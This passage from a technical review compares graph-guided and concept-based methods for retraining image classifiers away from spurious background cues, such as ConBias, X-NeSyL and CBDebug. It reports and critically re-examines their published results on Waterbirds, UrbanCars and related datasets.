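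## Using the graph to change the training

After a test confirms that a classifier relies on water, a developer can use a graph to guide retraining in several ways, which differ mainly in how they identify wrong edges. *Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents ConBias, a method that finds concepts that appear more often with one class than with another and adds pictures until the counts match. *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations* (Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues, 2021) uses a graph drawn up by art historians to determine which training errors to penalize more heavily. *The two-way knowledge interaction interface between humans and neural networks* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that extracts a graph from the classifier, lets a person correct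 it, and trains the classifier to follow the correction.

| Method | Source of the graph | What marks an edge as wrong | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConBias | Counts in the training data | Unequal counts between classes | The training pictures |
| X-NeSyL | Art historians | Disagreement with the historians' graph | The weights in the loss |
| Two-way interface | The classifier's internal features | A person's judgement | The outputs the classifier learns to imitate |

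None of the three studies first changed a cue in otherwise identical pictures to confirm that the classifier relied on it.

### How ConBias chooses pictures to add

ConBias needs a list of the objects in every training picture, which can come from captions or annotations. It makes a node for each class and each concept, joins two nodes if they appear in the same picture, and labels the edge with the number of pictures they share. The graph for Waterbirds has 66 nodes and 865 edges, and the one for UrbanCars has 19 nodes and 106 edges.

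It then looks for *cliques*, sets of nodes that are all joined to one another, such as "landbird", "beach" and "ocean". Only combinations of concepts that occur with every class qualify. If $n_i(C)$ is the number of pictures of class $i$ that contain the whole combination $C$, ConBias asks for

$$\hat n_i(C)=\max_j n_j(C)-n_i(C)$$

new pictures of class $i$. It starts with the largest combinations, because a new picture of a beach and an ocean also adds one to the count for each concept separately. Chakraborty and colleagues limited the size of the cliques to four, since the number of possible combinations grows exponentially.

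Suppose a bird collection has the following counts, and beach and ocean are the only pair of concepts that occurs with both classes. **The numbers are invented.**

| Pictures that contain | Landbirds | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Beach and ocean | 5 | 45 |
| Beach | 20 | 60 |
| Ocean | 10 | 90 |
| Tree | 200 | 12 |

ConBias balances the pair first. Landbirds are 40 pictures short, so ConBias requests 40 pictures of landbirds with both a beach and an ocean. This raises the landbird count to 60 for beach, which matches the waterbird count, and to 50 for ocean. ConBias then requests 40 more landbirds with an ocean and 188 waterbirds with a tree. If it had balanced beach and ocean separately first, adding the 40 pictures for the pair would have given landbirds more pictures than waterbirds for both concepts.

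The published pseudocode stops before it reaches combinations of size one, although the method described in the text also balances single concepts. The pseudocode and the text agree if the class label counts towards a combination's size, as it does in one of the paper's examples.

To make a picture, Chakraborty and colleagues prompt Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with the concepts, for example "a photo of beach, and ocean". They use CLIP to discard results that don't match the prompt. They then cut the object out of a real training picture of the class that needs more examples, using its annotated outline, and paste it onto the generated background. They call this inpainting, but the generator never redraws the object, so the bird keeps its real bill and feet. They then train a ResNet-50 on the original and added pictures with the usual loss.

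### Counts do not identify core features

Because ConBias works from a co-occurrence graph, it diagnoses the training data and not the classifier. It also doesn't distinguish core features from spurious cues. Its list for Waterbirds includes "duck", "seagull", "pelican", "beak" and "wing" as well as "ocean" and "tree". If a caption mentioned a duck in even one landbird picture, "duck" would occur with both classes, almost certainly more often with waterbirds. ConBias would then request pictures of landbirds with ducks, and the classifier would learn from pictures of ducks labelled "landbird".

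ConBias considers only combinations that occur with every class, which prevents some of these mistakes but also makes it miss the most extreme shortcuts. If the carton watermark in ImageNet appeared only in carton images, ConBias would not report it. A concept that occurs with only one class may be a core feature or a perfect shortcut, and we can't tell which from counts.

### Results on three datasets

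Chakraborty and colleagues compared ConBias with three other ways of adding variety to the training data. RandAug distorts pictures at random, and CutMix pastes patches of one training picture into another. ALIA uses a language model to write descriptions of varied settings, then edits pictures to match the descriptions. The third dataset, COCO-GB, contains photographs of men and women, and most everyday objects in it appear more often with men.

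In the balanced test set for Waterbirds, half of each class is on each background. The shifted set contains only landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The table shows mean accuracy over three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.4 to 1.2 points.

| Training | Waterbirds, balanced | Waterbirds, shifted | UrbanCars, balanced | UrbanCars, shifted | COCO-GB, balanced | COCO-GB, shifted |
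|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.1% | 44.9% | 73.5% | 40.5% | 58.5% | 51.9% |
| RandAug | 73.7% | 60.2% | 76.3% | 46.1% | 55.8% | 50.2% |
| CutMix | 67.9% | 45.6% | 74.4% | 39.3% | 57.4% | 51.2% |
| ALIA | 69.6% | 48.2% | 74.0% | 42.5% | 58.7% | 52.4% |
| ConBias | 77.9% | 69.3% | 78.3% | 52.9% | 58.8% | 51.4% |

ConBias produced clear gains on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. On the shifted Waterbirds set, it raised accuracy by 24.4 points, but RandAug, which uses no information about the cue, raised it by 15.3. The baseline was also weak. It averaged 44.9% on the two groups with unusual backgrounds, while the ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the standard way scored at least 60.0% on every group.

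The gain may have come with lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. If half of the balanced Waterbirds set resembles the shifted set, the rest of the balanced score must come from the other half. This implies that accuracy on birds with their usual backgrounds fell from about 89.3% to 86.5%.

It is unclear how much of the UrbanCars gain would carry over to a different kind of classifier. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) compared debiasing methods with a baseline, a linear classifier trained on CLIP's frozen features without debiasing. Most of the methods had lower worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars than the baseline.

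On COCO-GB, ConBias made no measurable difference. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that they added too few pictures. They added only 260 to a training set of 32,582, to match ALIA, which discards many of the pictures it generates. When they added more, accuracy improved up to about 1,000 pictures and then declined.

Both the choice of concepts and the method of making pictures contributed to ConBias's gains. When Chakraborty and colleagues replaced the pasting procedure with InstructPix2Pix, the image editor that ALIA uses, ConBias scored 60.5% on the shifted Waterbirds set. This was 12.3 points above ALIA with the same editor, so ConBias seems to have chosen better concepts, but its score was almost the same as RandAug's. Pasting the original bird onto a new background added another 8.8 points. They attribute this difference to the editor sometimes altering the bird. *BiasEdit* (2026),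 a later method that detects suspect attributes without being given them in advance, deliberately edits both the cue and the attributes that define the class, so it depends more on the editor's accuracy.

### What the graph adds to plain counts

A clique in the ConBias graph doesn't show that its concepts all appear in the same picture. If one waterbird picture has a beach and an ocean, another an ocean and a boat, and a third a beach and a boat, all three concepts form a clique with "waterbird", although no picture contains all three. ConBias therefore has to count each combination in the pictures themselves. A program could list and count these combinations without building a graph.

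Counting combinations of concepts would probably work better than counting concepts one at a time, because balancing each concept separately can leave their combinations unbalanced. For example, a training set could have equal numbers of urban and country cars with cows, and equal numbers on forest roads, while most pictures with both a cow and a forest road still showed country cars.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on UrbanCars by adding pictures with unusual backgrounds, pictures with unusual objects, or a mix of the two kinds. No added picture had both an unusual background and an unusual object. Values closer to zero are better for all three UrbanCars gaps.

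| Added pictures | Balanced | Shifted | Background gap | Object gap | Gap for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 40.4% | −11.2 | −21.5 | −54.8 |
| Backgrounds only | 78.5% | 51.9% | −5.0 | −19.4 | −38.0 |
| Objects only | 77.0% | 47.3% | −6.3 | −19.2 | −47.3 |
| Backgrounds and objects separately | 78.1% | 51.3% | −5.6 | −23.2 | −47.6 |
| Combinations (ConBias) | 79.4% | 53.2% | −6.0 | −18.4 | −41.4 |

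Counting combinations gives the highest accuracy, but it beats counting backgrounds alone by only 0.9 points on the balanced set and 1.3 on the shifted set. ConBias scored 1.1 points lower on the balanced set in the main results than it does here, a larger difference than its 0.9-point lead.

Combinations don't do best on most of the gaps either. The drop when both cues mismatch is smaller for backgrounds alone (−38.0) than for ConBias (−41.4), although Chakraborty and colleagues state that ConBias has the smallest. Backgrounds alone also give the smallest background gap. ConBias is best only on the object gap, and most of that gap remains, since it narrowed from −21.5 to −18.4.

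Another way to test whether a graph matters is to replace only the graph. *GRAPE* (2026) did this for a chest X-ray model, using a graph of diseases that tend to occur together. The study changed how common four findings were in the training set and rebuilt the graph, which gained 12 edges and lost two. When only the graph changed, the model's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for each finding, stayed at 0.6002 because the deployed model didn't use the graph. Retraining on the changed data with the new graph raised the score to 0.6321, but that gain could have come from the data alone, and the study ran the test only once.

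### Generated pictures as a new cue

ConBias adds generated pictures only to the class with the lower count, so some classes get more of them than others. The classifier could then use traces left by the generator as a new spurious cue.

The group sizes in Waterbirds show how strong this cue could be. Suppose ConBias had only two concepts, land and water, and balanced them fully. The numbers below are rounded and are calculated from the 56 waterbirds on land and the 95% correlation in each class.

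| | Original pictures | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,500 | 0 |
| Waterbirds on land | 60 | 3,440 |
| Landbirds on water | 180 | 880 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,060 | 0 |

In the combined set, each background has equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds, so the background alone no longer predicts the label. But every generated picture of land shows a waterbird, and every generated picture of water shows a landbird. About 80% of the generated pictures show waterbirds. A classifier that used only the background and whether the picture was generated would be right on about 97% of this training set. On original pictures, it would still depend on the background.

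Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) prove that this problem holds more generally in *From Fake to Real*. Under their assumptions, adding synthetic pictures cannot make the label independent of the pair formed by the cue and the picture's source, because the original pictures remain in the set and the cue still predicts the label among them.

ConBias can't have fully suffered from the problem on Waterbirds or UrbanCars, because accuracy on their shifted test sets rose. Its pasting procedure probably helps, because the original pictures in both datasets are also composites, so the pasted edges of a bird or a car don't reveal which pictures are new. To identify the new ones, a network would have to recognise the generated background.

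The risk is greater for COCO-GB, which consists of ordinary photographs. The generated pictures there show mainly women, because most objects in the original set appear more often with men. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the decline after about 1,000 pictures to the growing number of unusual examples in the training set, but a growing association between generated pictures and the label "woman" would also explain it. They give no totals per class and didn't test whether their classifiers could recognise generated pictures.

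A direct check would be to paste every object in the training set onto a generated background, including the birds that keep their usual surroundings. All the pictures would then have the same source, so the source could not help predict the label. If accuracy on the original shifted test set improved, the uneven additions had probably been hurting accuracy.

Qraitem and colleagues instead train the network first on synthetic pictures, with equal numbers in every group, and then on real pictures. The network never sees both sources in one stage, so it can't use the difference between them to predict the label. But it may relearn the original cue in the second stage, so they combine that stage with methods that give rare groups more weight.

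They compared two-stage training with mixing the same number of synthetic pictures into the real data, either to fill the gaps between groups or as a balanced extra set. Two-stage training matched or beat both kinds of mixing on all three datasets. On the face dataset UTK-Face, its worst-group accuracy was more than ten points higher when 95% of each class had the majority value of the cue. Their generator made the whole picture, including the face or animal, so its traces may have been easier to learn than those in ConBias.

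### Comparing a classifier with an expert graph

X-NeSyL uses a graph to change how much each training error counts, instead of adding pictures. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues applied it to MonuMAI, a collection of 1,092 photographs of building façades in four architectural styles, which Chorna and colleagues later used. Art experts marked 4,583 examples of 14 architectural elements in the photographs.

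The graph links each style to its typical elements. A link has the value +1 and a missing link has the value −1, so any element not listed for a style counts as evidence against it. A horseshoe arch, for instance, counts for Hispanic-Muslim architecture and against the other three styles. If the graph omits a typical element of a style, training will penalise the classifier for using that element as evidence for the style.

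The classifier works in two stages. A detector first finds elements in the picture and adds up its confidence for each kind, producing 14 numbers. A small network then predicts the style from those numbers alone. The second stage has no direct access to the sky or the trees, although they could still affect how the detector classifies an arch.

To measure how each element affects the prediction, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues calculate *SHAP values*. For each element, this method considers the different orders in which the elements could be added to the input and averages the change in output when that element arrives. Suppose a façade has two detected elements, and the small network gives these probabilities for "Hispanic-Muslim". **The numbers are invented.**

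| Elements in the input | Probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.25 |
| Horseshoe arch | 0.65 |
| Rounded arch | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.95 |

The rounded arch adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.45 for the horseshoe arch. If $S$ is the SHAP value and $K$ the value in the experts' graph, the disagreement is

$$\beta=\max(0,\,-K S)$$

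The horseshoe arch has $K=1$, so its disagreement is zero. The rounded arch has $K=-1$, because the graph links it only to Renaissance and Baroque buildings, and its disagreement is $\beta=0.25$. The method converts $\beta$ into a weight on the training loss, either $1+\beta=1.25$ or $e^{\beta}\approx1.28$. It can apply this weight only to the boxes that the detector labels "rounded arch", or apply the largest weight in the picture to every box. During this training, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues retrain the small network at each pass through the data and use it to recalculate the SHAP values.

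The extra weight acts on the detector, not on the small network that predicts the style. If the detector mistook a horseshoe arch for a rounded one, the extra weight trains it to correct the mistake. If the façade really has a rounded arch, the detector is already right, and the weight only trains it to recognise the arch more reliably. No part of the loss trains the small network to stop treating rounded arches as evidence for the Hispanic-Muslim style. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues mention penalising the classification stage as an alternative but didn't try it.

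### Results on MonuMAI and PASCAL-Part

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues measured agreement with the experts by turning each picture's SHAP values into a small graph and counting the edges that differ from the expert graph. Fewer differing edges mean closer agreement. They repeated the experiment on PASCAL-Part, a collection of pictures of objects such as animals and vehicles with their parts marked.

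| Weighting of the loss | MonuMAI accuracy | MonuMAI differing edges | PASCAL-Part accuracy | PASCAL-Part differing edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 0.93 | 82.4% | 0.45 |
| $1+\beta$, by box | 86.3% | 0.69 | 79.7% | 0.65 |
| $e^{\beta}$, by box | 88.6% | 1.16 | 81.0% | 0.55 |
| $1+\beta$, by picture | 87.2% | 0.55 | 80.3% | 0.42 |
| $e^{\beta}$, by picture | 88.6% | 1.09 | 82.7% | 0.56 |

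The best result for agreement is the fall from 0.93 to 0.55 on MonuMAI. But both exponential versions made agreement worse on that dataset, and three of the four versions made it worse on PASCAL-Part. The fourth version improved agreement on both datasets, but only slightly on PASCAL-Part, where accuracy also fell by about two points.

The differences in accuracy on MonuMAI are small. Every accuracy in the paper for this dataset corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 219, which is about the expected size of the test set. If the test set has 219 pictures, a model with 87.2% accuracy classified one more picture correctly than a model with 86.8%, and a model with 88.6% classified four more than the model with 86.8%. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that training and the calculation of SHAP values both involve randomness, but they report no repeated runs.

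They blame the weaker PASCAL-Part results partly on the dataset's graph, which uses the same label for similar parts of different objects. If a picture shows a person in front of some sheep, the detector may find the sheep's legs. Because the graph links "leg" to "person", those legs count as good evidence for a person, even though they are the kind of background cue that the method should discourage.

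The experiments also show that the graph can do little by itself. When Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues classified the façades by adding up the detected elements typical of each style, without training the second stage, accuracy was only 54.8%. One likely reason is that Renaissance and Baroque share rounded arches, lintelled doorways and portholes, which make up about 43% of all the marked elements. The researchers also wrote a formal ontology and tried to predict the style as a missing link in it, without success.

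None of these experiments planted a spurious cue or tested a known one. Closer agreement with art historians helps explain predictions, but it doesn't show that the classifier would give the same answer if the trees around a building changed.

### Editing a graph from the classifier

He and colleagues let a person see and correct what the classifier seems to use. Their graph is a *structural concept graph*, which Ge (2021) introduced in *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks* to explain predictions. Its nodes are visual concepts, and its edges describe how those concepts relate in the picture.

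The program finds the concepts for a class by cutting pictures of that class into patches and grouping patches that produce similar activations. It then ranks the groups by importance with a method such as TCAV and uses the highest-ranked ones, for example the top four, as the nodes. Each edge records the positions of two concepts in the picture and a trainable number for how strongly one depends on the other.

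Before cutting up the pictures, the program limits its search using Grad-CAM, which highlights the areas that most affect the classifier's score. He and colleagues intend this to exclude most of the background. But if the classifier relies on the background, Grad-CAM may highlight that too, so a spurious cue can still enter the graph.

*A Graphical Framework for Knowledge Exchange between Humans and Neural Networks* gives examples of this from GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet. Its graph for "school bus" includes a patch of foliage, and its graph for "zebra" includes a patch of grass. The user can replace these with other concepts that the program found for the class, or add and remove edges. The paper also suggests replacing the school bus's wheel, which is part of a bus and not a spurious cue, because other vehicles have wheels too. The user therefore decides both what belongs to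 the class and what distinguishes it from similar classes.

A picture then goes through the following steps:

1. The program compares patches of the picture with the concepts in each edited class graph and builds a graph of the ones it finds.
2. A *graph network*, a neural network that takes a graph as its input, learns to predict the class from these picture graphs and the correct labels.
3. A copy of the original classifier learns to imitate the graph network on the edited classes and the original classifier on all the others.

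The last step is a form of *distillation*, in which one network learns from the output probabilities of another. Let $o_c$ be the original classifier's probability for class $c$, and $g_c$ the graph network's probability, which covers only the edited classes. The target for the copy is

$$p_c=\begin{cases}P\,g_c & \text{if } c \text{ is an edited class}\\ o_c & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{with } P=\sum_{c\ \text{edited}}o_c$$

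If $q_c$ is the copy's probability and $y$ the correct label, the loss is

$$L=-\alpha\sum_c p_c\log q_c-\beta\log q_y$$

The first term rewards imitation, the second rewards correct answers, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set their relative importance. He and colleagues also smooth the probabilities in the first term, but this formula leaves out the smoothing.

As an invented example, suppose the original classifier gives three edited classes probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10, and all other classes 0.10 together. The graph network gives the three classes 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10. Then $P=0.90$, and the targets for the three classes are 0.18, 0.63 and 0.09. The edit changes which of the three classes is most likely, but their total is still 0.90. If a spurious cue makes the classifier confuse an edited class with an unedited one, these targets preserve the confusion, and only the correct labels in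 the second term can reduce it.

### The aircraft carrier experiment

He and colleagues trained VGG-16, an older image network, on 30 kinds of military and other objects, with 70 training and 70 test pictures for each. The network often confused three kinds of aircraft carrier, so they edited the graphs for those classes. As a control, they repeated the graph training and distillation without any edits.

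| Class | Main edits | Original | Control | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 001 | Replaced a background concept with the ship's island; removed an edge | 69% | 69% | 74% |
| Type 002 | Removed one edge and added a two-way edge | 71% | 70% | 76% |
| Admiral Kuznetsov | Replaced the edge of the deck with the hull number | 59% | 58% | 66% |

The control shows that distillation alone didn't produce the gain. But the three classes have only 210 test pictures in total, and the edited version classified about 12 more correctly than the original. He and colleagues report no repeated runs. They also didn't try random edits, which would have shown whether the person's knowledge mattered or whether any change to the graphs would have helped.

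Only one edit removed a background concept, and accuracy for that class rose by five percentage points. Accuracy rose by the same amount for Type 002, where only the edges changed. This is some evidence that relations between concepts can matter, but the gain amounts to three or four pictures. The hull number is a questionable replacement if the aim is to avoid shortcuts. It identifies a ship well when it is visible, but a classifier that relies on it may fail when the ship faces the other way or has been repainted.

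Average accuracy on the 27 unedited classes was 89.3% before the change and 89.7% afterwards. This is the clearest check for side effects in any of the three studies, although an average can hide negative flips. He and colleagues didn't test the carriers against different backgrounds, so the experiment shows that accuracy improved, but not that the classifier relies less on the background.

### Retraining from an external knowledge graph

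The graphs in ConBias and the two-way interface come from the data or the classifier. X-NeSyL uses outside knowledge, but experts had to write its graph for four styles. *A Graphical Framework for Knowledge Exchange between Humans and Neural Networks* criticises this need for extensive expertise. Using a large public knowledge graph such as ConceptNet could reduce that work.

*Knowledge-Aware Neuron Interpretation for Scene Classification* comes closest to this. It takes the core concepts of each kind of scene from ConceptNet and uses them to alter a scene classifier's behaviour. The paper reports an improvement of over 26% in the original model's performance. Better performance on scenes doesn't by itself show that the classifier relies less on any particular cue.

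*Aligning Knowledge Graphs Provided by Humans and Generated from Neural Networks* (2024) tests a more direct connection between a person's graph and a network. A person states, for example, which handwritten digits contain a curve, a cross or a straight line, and the method aligns a graph generated from the network with these statements. With 15 statements, every human concept had a match in the network's graph, and the average consistency was 0.993. But handwritten digits have few background objects, and the experiments concern how well the two graphs match.

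No published study appears to use an external knowledge graph to retrain a classifier and then test both the targeted cue and the rest of the classifier's behaviour. Existing methods could be combined to do this. ConBias could use "is a" and "has part" relations from an external graph to remove "duck", "beak" and "wing" from its concept list before balancing, so that it would not treat them as cues. ConceptScope could label concepts in unannotated pictures, although Choi and Lim found that it predicted concepts less well on specialised collections, such as facial expressions and textures. A developer would still have to review the remaining concepts.

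## Retraining against named concepts without a graph

A developer who already suspects that a bird classifier relies on water in the background doesn't need a graph to retrain it. It may be enough to record the background of each picture, or to list the concepts that the classifier shouldn't use. A graph-guided method has to beat these simpler approaches or match them with less human work.

### Retraining with group labels

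*GroupDRO*, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training pictures in group $g$. The method needs a group label, such as "waterbird on land", for every training picture. It also needs strong regularisation, because a large network can fit all its training pictures almost perfectly, leaving no worst group to improve. With ordinary settings, Sagawa and colleagues got 41.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, the same as with standard training. A much stronger penalty on large weights raised it to 86.7%, and early stopping raised it to 88.3%.

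*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) avoids labelling the groups in the training set. The method trains a network briefly, collects the training pictures it gets wrong, and trains a second network with extra copies of those pictures. On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. The second network's worst-group accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 72.6% for standard training and 91.4% for GroupDRO. However, Liu and colleagues still used group labels on a separate validation set to choose settings such as the length of the first run. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was only 62.5%. For Waterbirds, 119 labelled validation pictures were enough.

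*Last-layer retraining* refits only the last layer of a network that has been trained in the standard way. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, did this with a small set containing equal numbers from each group. The method can work if the network has learned the core features but gives the cue too much weight. To check whether it had, they replaced the backgrounds of test pictures with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% for a ResNet-50 trained on the usual 95% correlation, and from 38.4% to 94% for a network trained on a perfect correlation. Both networks started from ImageNet weights, so they may have learned many of the features they used to recognize birds before they were trained on Waterbirds.

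The core features don't always reach the last layer. In one artificial task, each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and the digit predicted the label perfectly. Kirichenko and colleagues could not accurately recover the vehicle type from the final features of a network trained on this task. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) addresses this kind of loss by retraining on selected features from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

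All three methods require someone to name the cue and label at least some pictures. This gets harder with several cues, since seven cues that can each be present or absent produce 128 combinations.

### Why deleting a concept may not remove the cue

A *concept bottleneck model* first scores a picture for each concept, then predicts the label from those scores alone, usually with a linear layer. A developer can see which concepts affect the prediction and delete one by setting its weight to zero.

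Other concepts may still carry the deleted concept's signal. In an invented example, water in a picture adds 0.8 to the score for "sea" and 0.5 to the score for "harbour", and the classifier weights these scores by 1.5 and 1.0 when it predicts "waterbird". Water then adds $1.5\times0.8+1.0\times0.5=1.7$ to the "waterbird" score. Deleting "sea" reduces this to 0.5, but if the developer retrains on the same pictures, the weight on "harbour" can rise to 3.4 and restore the whole effect.

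Concepts that name parts of the bird can also carry the background signal. Choi and Lim's albatross test showed that the background affects CLIP's scores, so a score for "gull-like body" may depend partly on the sea.

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) reports this kind of substitution on Waterbirds. The original model's top five concepts for landbirds included "forest" and "tree". After deletion and ordinary retraining, "bamboo" appeared in the top five. The paper also describes the opposite problem, in which a model may have relied so heavily on the deleted concepts that it performs poorly without them.

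### How CBDebug retrains the model

Enouen and Galhotra developed CBDebug (Concept Bottleneck Debugger) to retrain a model after the deletion. A person first reviews the learned concepts and marks the ones to remove. CBDebug then takes three steps:

1. **Label.** It records the original model's scores for the removed concepts on every training picture. If the person marked "sea" and "forest", each picture gets two extra numbers, and nobody has to annotate the pictures by hand.
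2. **Reweight.** It gives more weight to pictures whose label and concept scores rarely occur together, such as waterbirds in a forest.
3. **Augment.** It adds images of the removed concepts to some of the pictures, mostly those with low weights, and keeps their labels.

To calculate the weights, CBDebug makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the class labels among the pictures, so that the label no longer depends on the background. A small classifier then learns to distinguish the real combinations of label and concept scores from the shuffled ones. If $\eta$ is its probability that a combination came from the shuffled copy, the picture's weight is

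$$u=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

With exact background labels and a perfect classifier, this would equal $\Pr(y)\Pr(v)/\Pr(y,v)$, where $y$ is the bird's class and $v$ is the background. The table compares those ideal weights, calculated from the group sizes, with the mean weights that Enouen and Galhotra report for one participant.

| Group | Training pictures | Ideal weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|---|
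| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

With the reported weights, images with land backgrounds make up about 39% of the total waterbird weight, up from 5%, but still about 88% of the landbird weight. The two shares would be equal if the background no longer predicted the class, so the reweighting removed much but not all of the correlation. One likely reason some remains is that the concept scores record the background imperfectly.

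Augmentation is meant to help with the rest. For a model whose concepts are image patches, CBDebug pastes patches of removed concepts into the picture. For a model with text concepts, it blends 75% of the original picture with 25% of a generated image of a removed concept. CBDebug picks the removed concept at random, so a picture of a waterbird on a lake might gain some bamboo, but it might also gain more water.

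### Results with people and with a language model

Enouen and Galhotra tested two kinds of bottleneck. PIP-Net finds its own concepts, typically 100–200 recurring image patches. Post-hoc CBM uses CLIP to score text concepts and ends up with about 10–30. CBDebug retrained all of PIP-Net but only the last layer of Post-hoc CBM.

Six computer science graduate students marked concepts for Waterbirds and for MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs in which the cue is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. In separate tests on Post-hoc CBM, which added CelebA and ISIC, GPT-3.5-turbo marked the concepts. ISIC is a collection of skin lesion images with cues such as rulers and ink marks.

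The table shows worst-group accuracy, except for ISIC, where it shows AUROC. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, so guessing would get 50%.

| Marked by | Model and dataset | Original | Deletion only | Deletion and ordinary retraining | Reweighting only | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 74.2% | 79.4% |
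| Students | PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Students | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 55.6% | 51.9% |
| Students | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 87.3% | 89.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 2.5% | 38.0% | 61.9% | 58.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5% | 79.6% | 83.0% | 84.1% | 87.5% |
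| GPT-3.5-turbo | Post-hoc CBM, CelebA | 8.7% | 6.5% | 22.2% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Post-hoc CBM, ISIC (AUROC) | 39.3% | 41.7% | 37.7% | 52.6% | 58.0% |

CBDebug improved on the original model in every row, and deletion alone often made Post-hoc CBM much worse. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that Post-hoc CBM is more sensitive to deletion because it has so few other concepts to use.

The largest gain with students, 26.1 points for Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, started from a very weak model. Even after the repair, its worst-group accuracy was 51.9%, below the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues got from a ResNet-50 with standard training. The results for this model had a standard deviation of 16 points. On CelebA, the worst group gained 42.6 points, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. The ISIC result is only slightly better than guessing and has a standard deviation of 11.6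 points.

Enouen and Galhotra also ran JTT on PIP-Net, and it scored 71.7% on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 79.4% for CBDebug. They tuned JTT by average accuracy to avoid using group labels, and Liu and colleagues found that JTT performs poorly when tuned this way. The comparison is therefore fair for developers without group labels, but those who can label a hundred or so validation pictures might do as well with JTT.

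Marking was fairly easy for image patches and difficult for text. On Waterbirds, the students' average agreement was 97.9% for PIP-Net and 51.4% for Post-hoc CBM. The instructions told the students about the wolf classifier that relied on snow, and the concept list for Post-hoc CBM included likely backgrounds from the start. The experiments therefore show how CBDebug performs when the cue is already on the list and the reviewer knows what to look for.

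### Concept-guided fine-tuning

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) starts from a list of concepts that the network should use. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, generates visual concepts for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings". Grounded-SAM, a program that outlines the parts of a picture matching a text prompt, then searches for each concept in 30 pictures of the class. Elisha and colleagues keep the concepts it finds in at least 15% of these pictures, which leaves 1,852 concepts for 500 ImageNet classes. They then combine the outlines of all the concepts found in each training picture into a single mask $S$.

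The method also needs a *relevance map*, which divides the credit for a prediction among the patches of the picture by working backwards through the network. If $\Phi_p$ is the relevance of patch $p$, between 0 and 1, the two main terms of the loss are

$$L_{\text{in}}=-\underset{p\in S}{\operatorname{mean}}\ \log\Phi_p,\qquad L_{\text{out}}=-\underset{p\notin S}{\operatorname{mean}}\ \log(1-\Phi_p)$$

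The first term rewards relevance inside the mask and the second penalises relevance outside it. For example, a background patch with a relevance of 0.6 contributes about 0.92 to the second mean, but only 0.11 if its relevance falls to 0.1. Elisha and colleagues give the outside term more than twice the weight of the inside term. To prevent accuracy from collapsing while the relevance map changes, a third term makes the network more confident in the class it already predicts, even if that class is wrong.

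They fine-tuned each network on only 1,500 pictures, three for each of the 500 classes. To find out which terms of the loss mattered, they trained ViT-B, a vision transformer, with one term removed at a time. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because standard classifiers fail on them, ObjectNet varies the background, viewpoint and pose of objects, and ImageNet-R contains art, cartoons and sculptures.

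| Training | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 81.5% | 16.1% | 35.1% | 33.8% |
| All three terms | 82.6% | 24.1% | 42.3% | 36.3% |
| Without the outside term | 82.5% | 19.1% | 41.7% | 35.1% |
| Without the inside term | 81.3% | 24.1% | 42.1% | 34.4% |
| Without the third term | 79.8% | 18.0% | 39.7% | 34.3% |
| Correct labels in the third term | 82.6% | 21.4% | 41.6% | 34.6% |

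The inside term made no difference on ImageNet-A, where most of the gain depended on suppressing relevance outside the mask and keeping the original predictions stable. On ImageNet-R, the inside term accounted for about two points of the gain.

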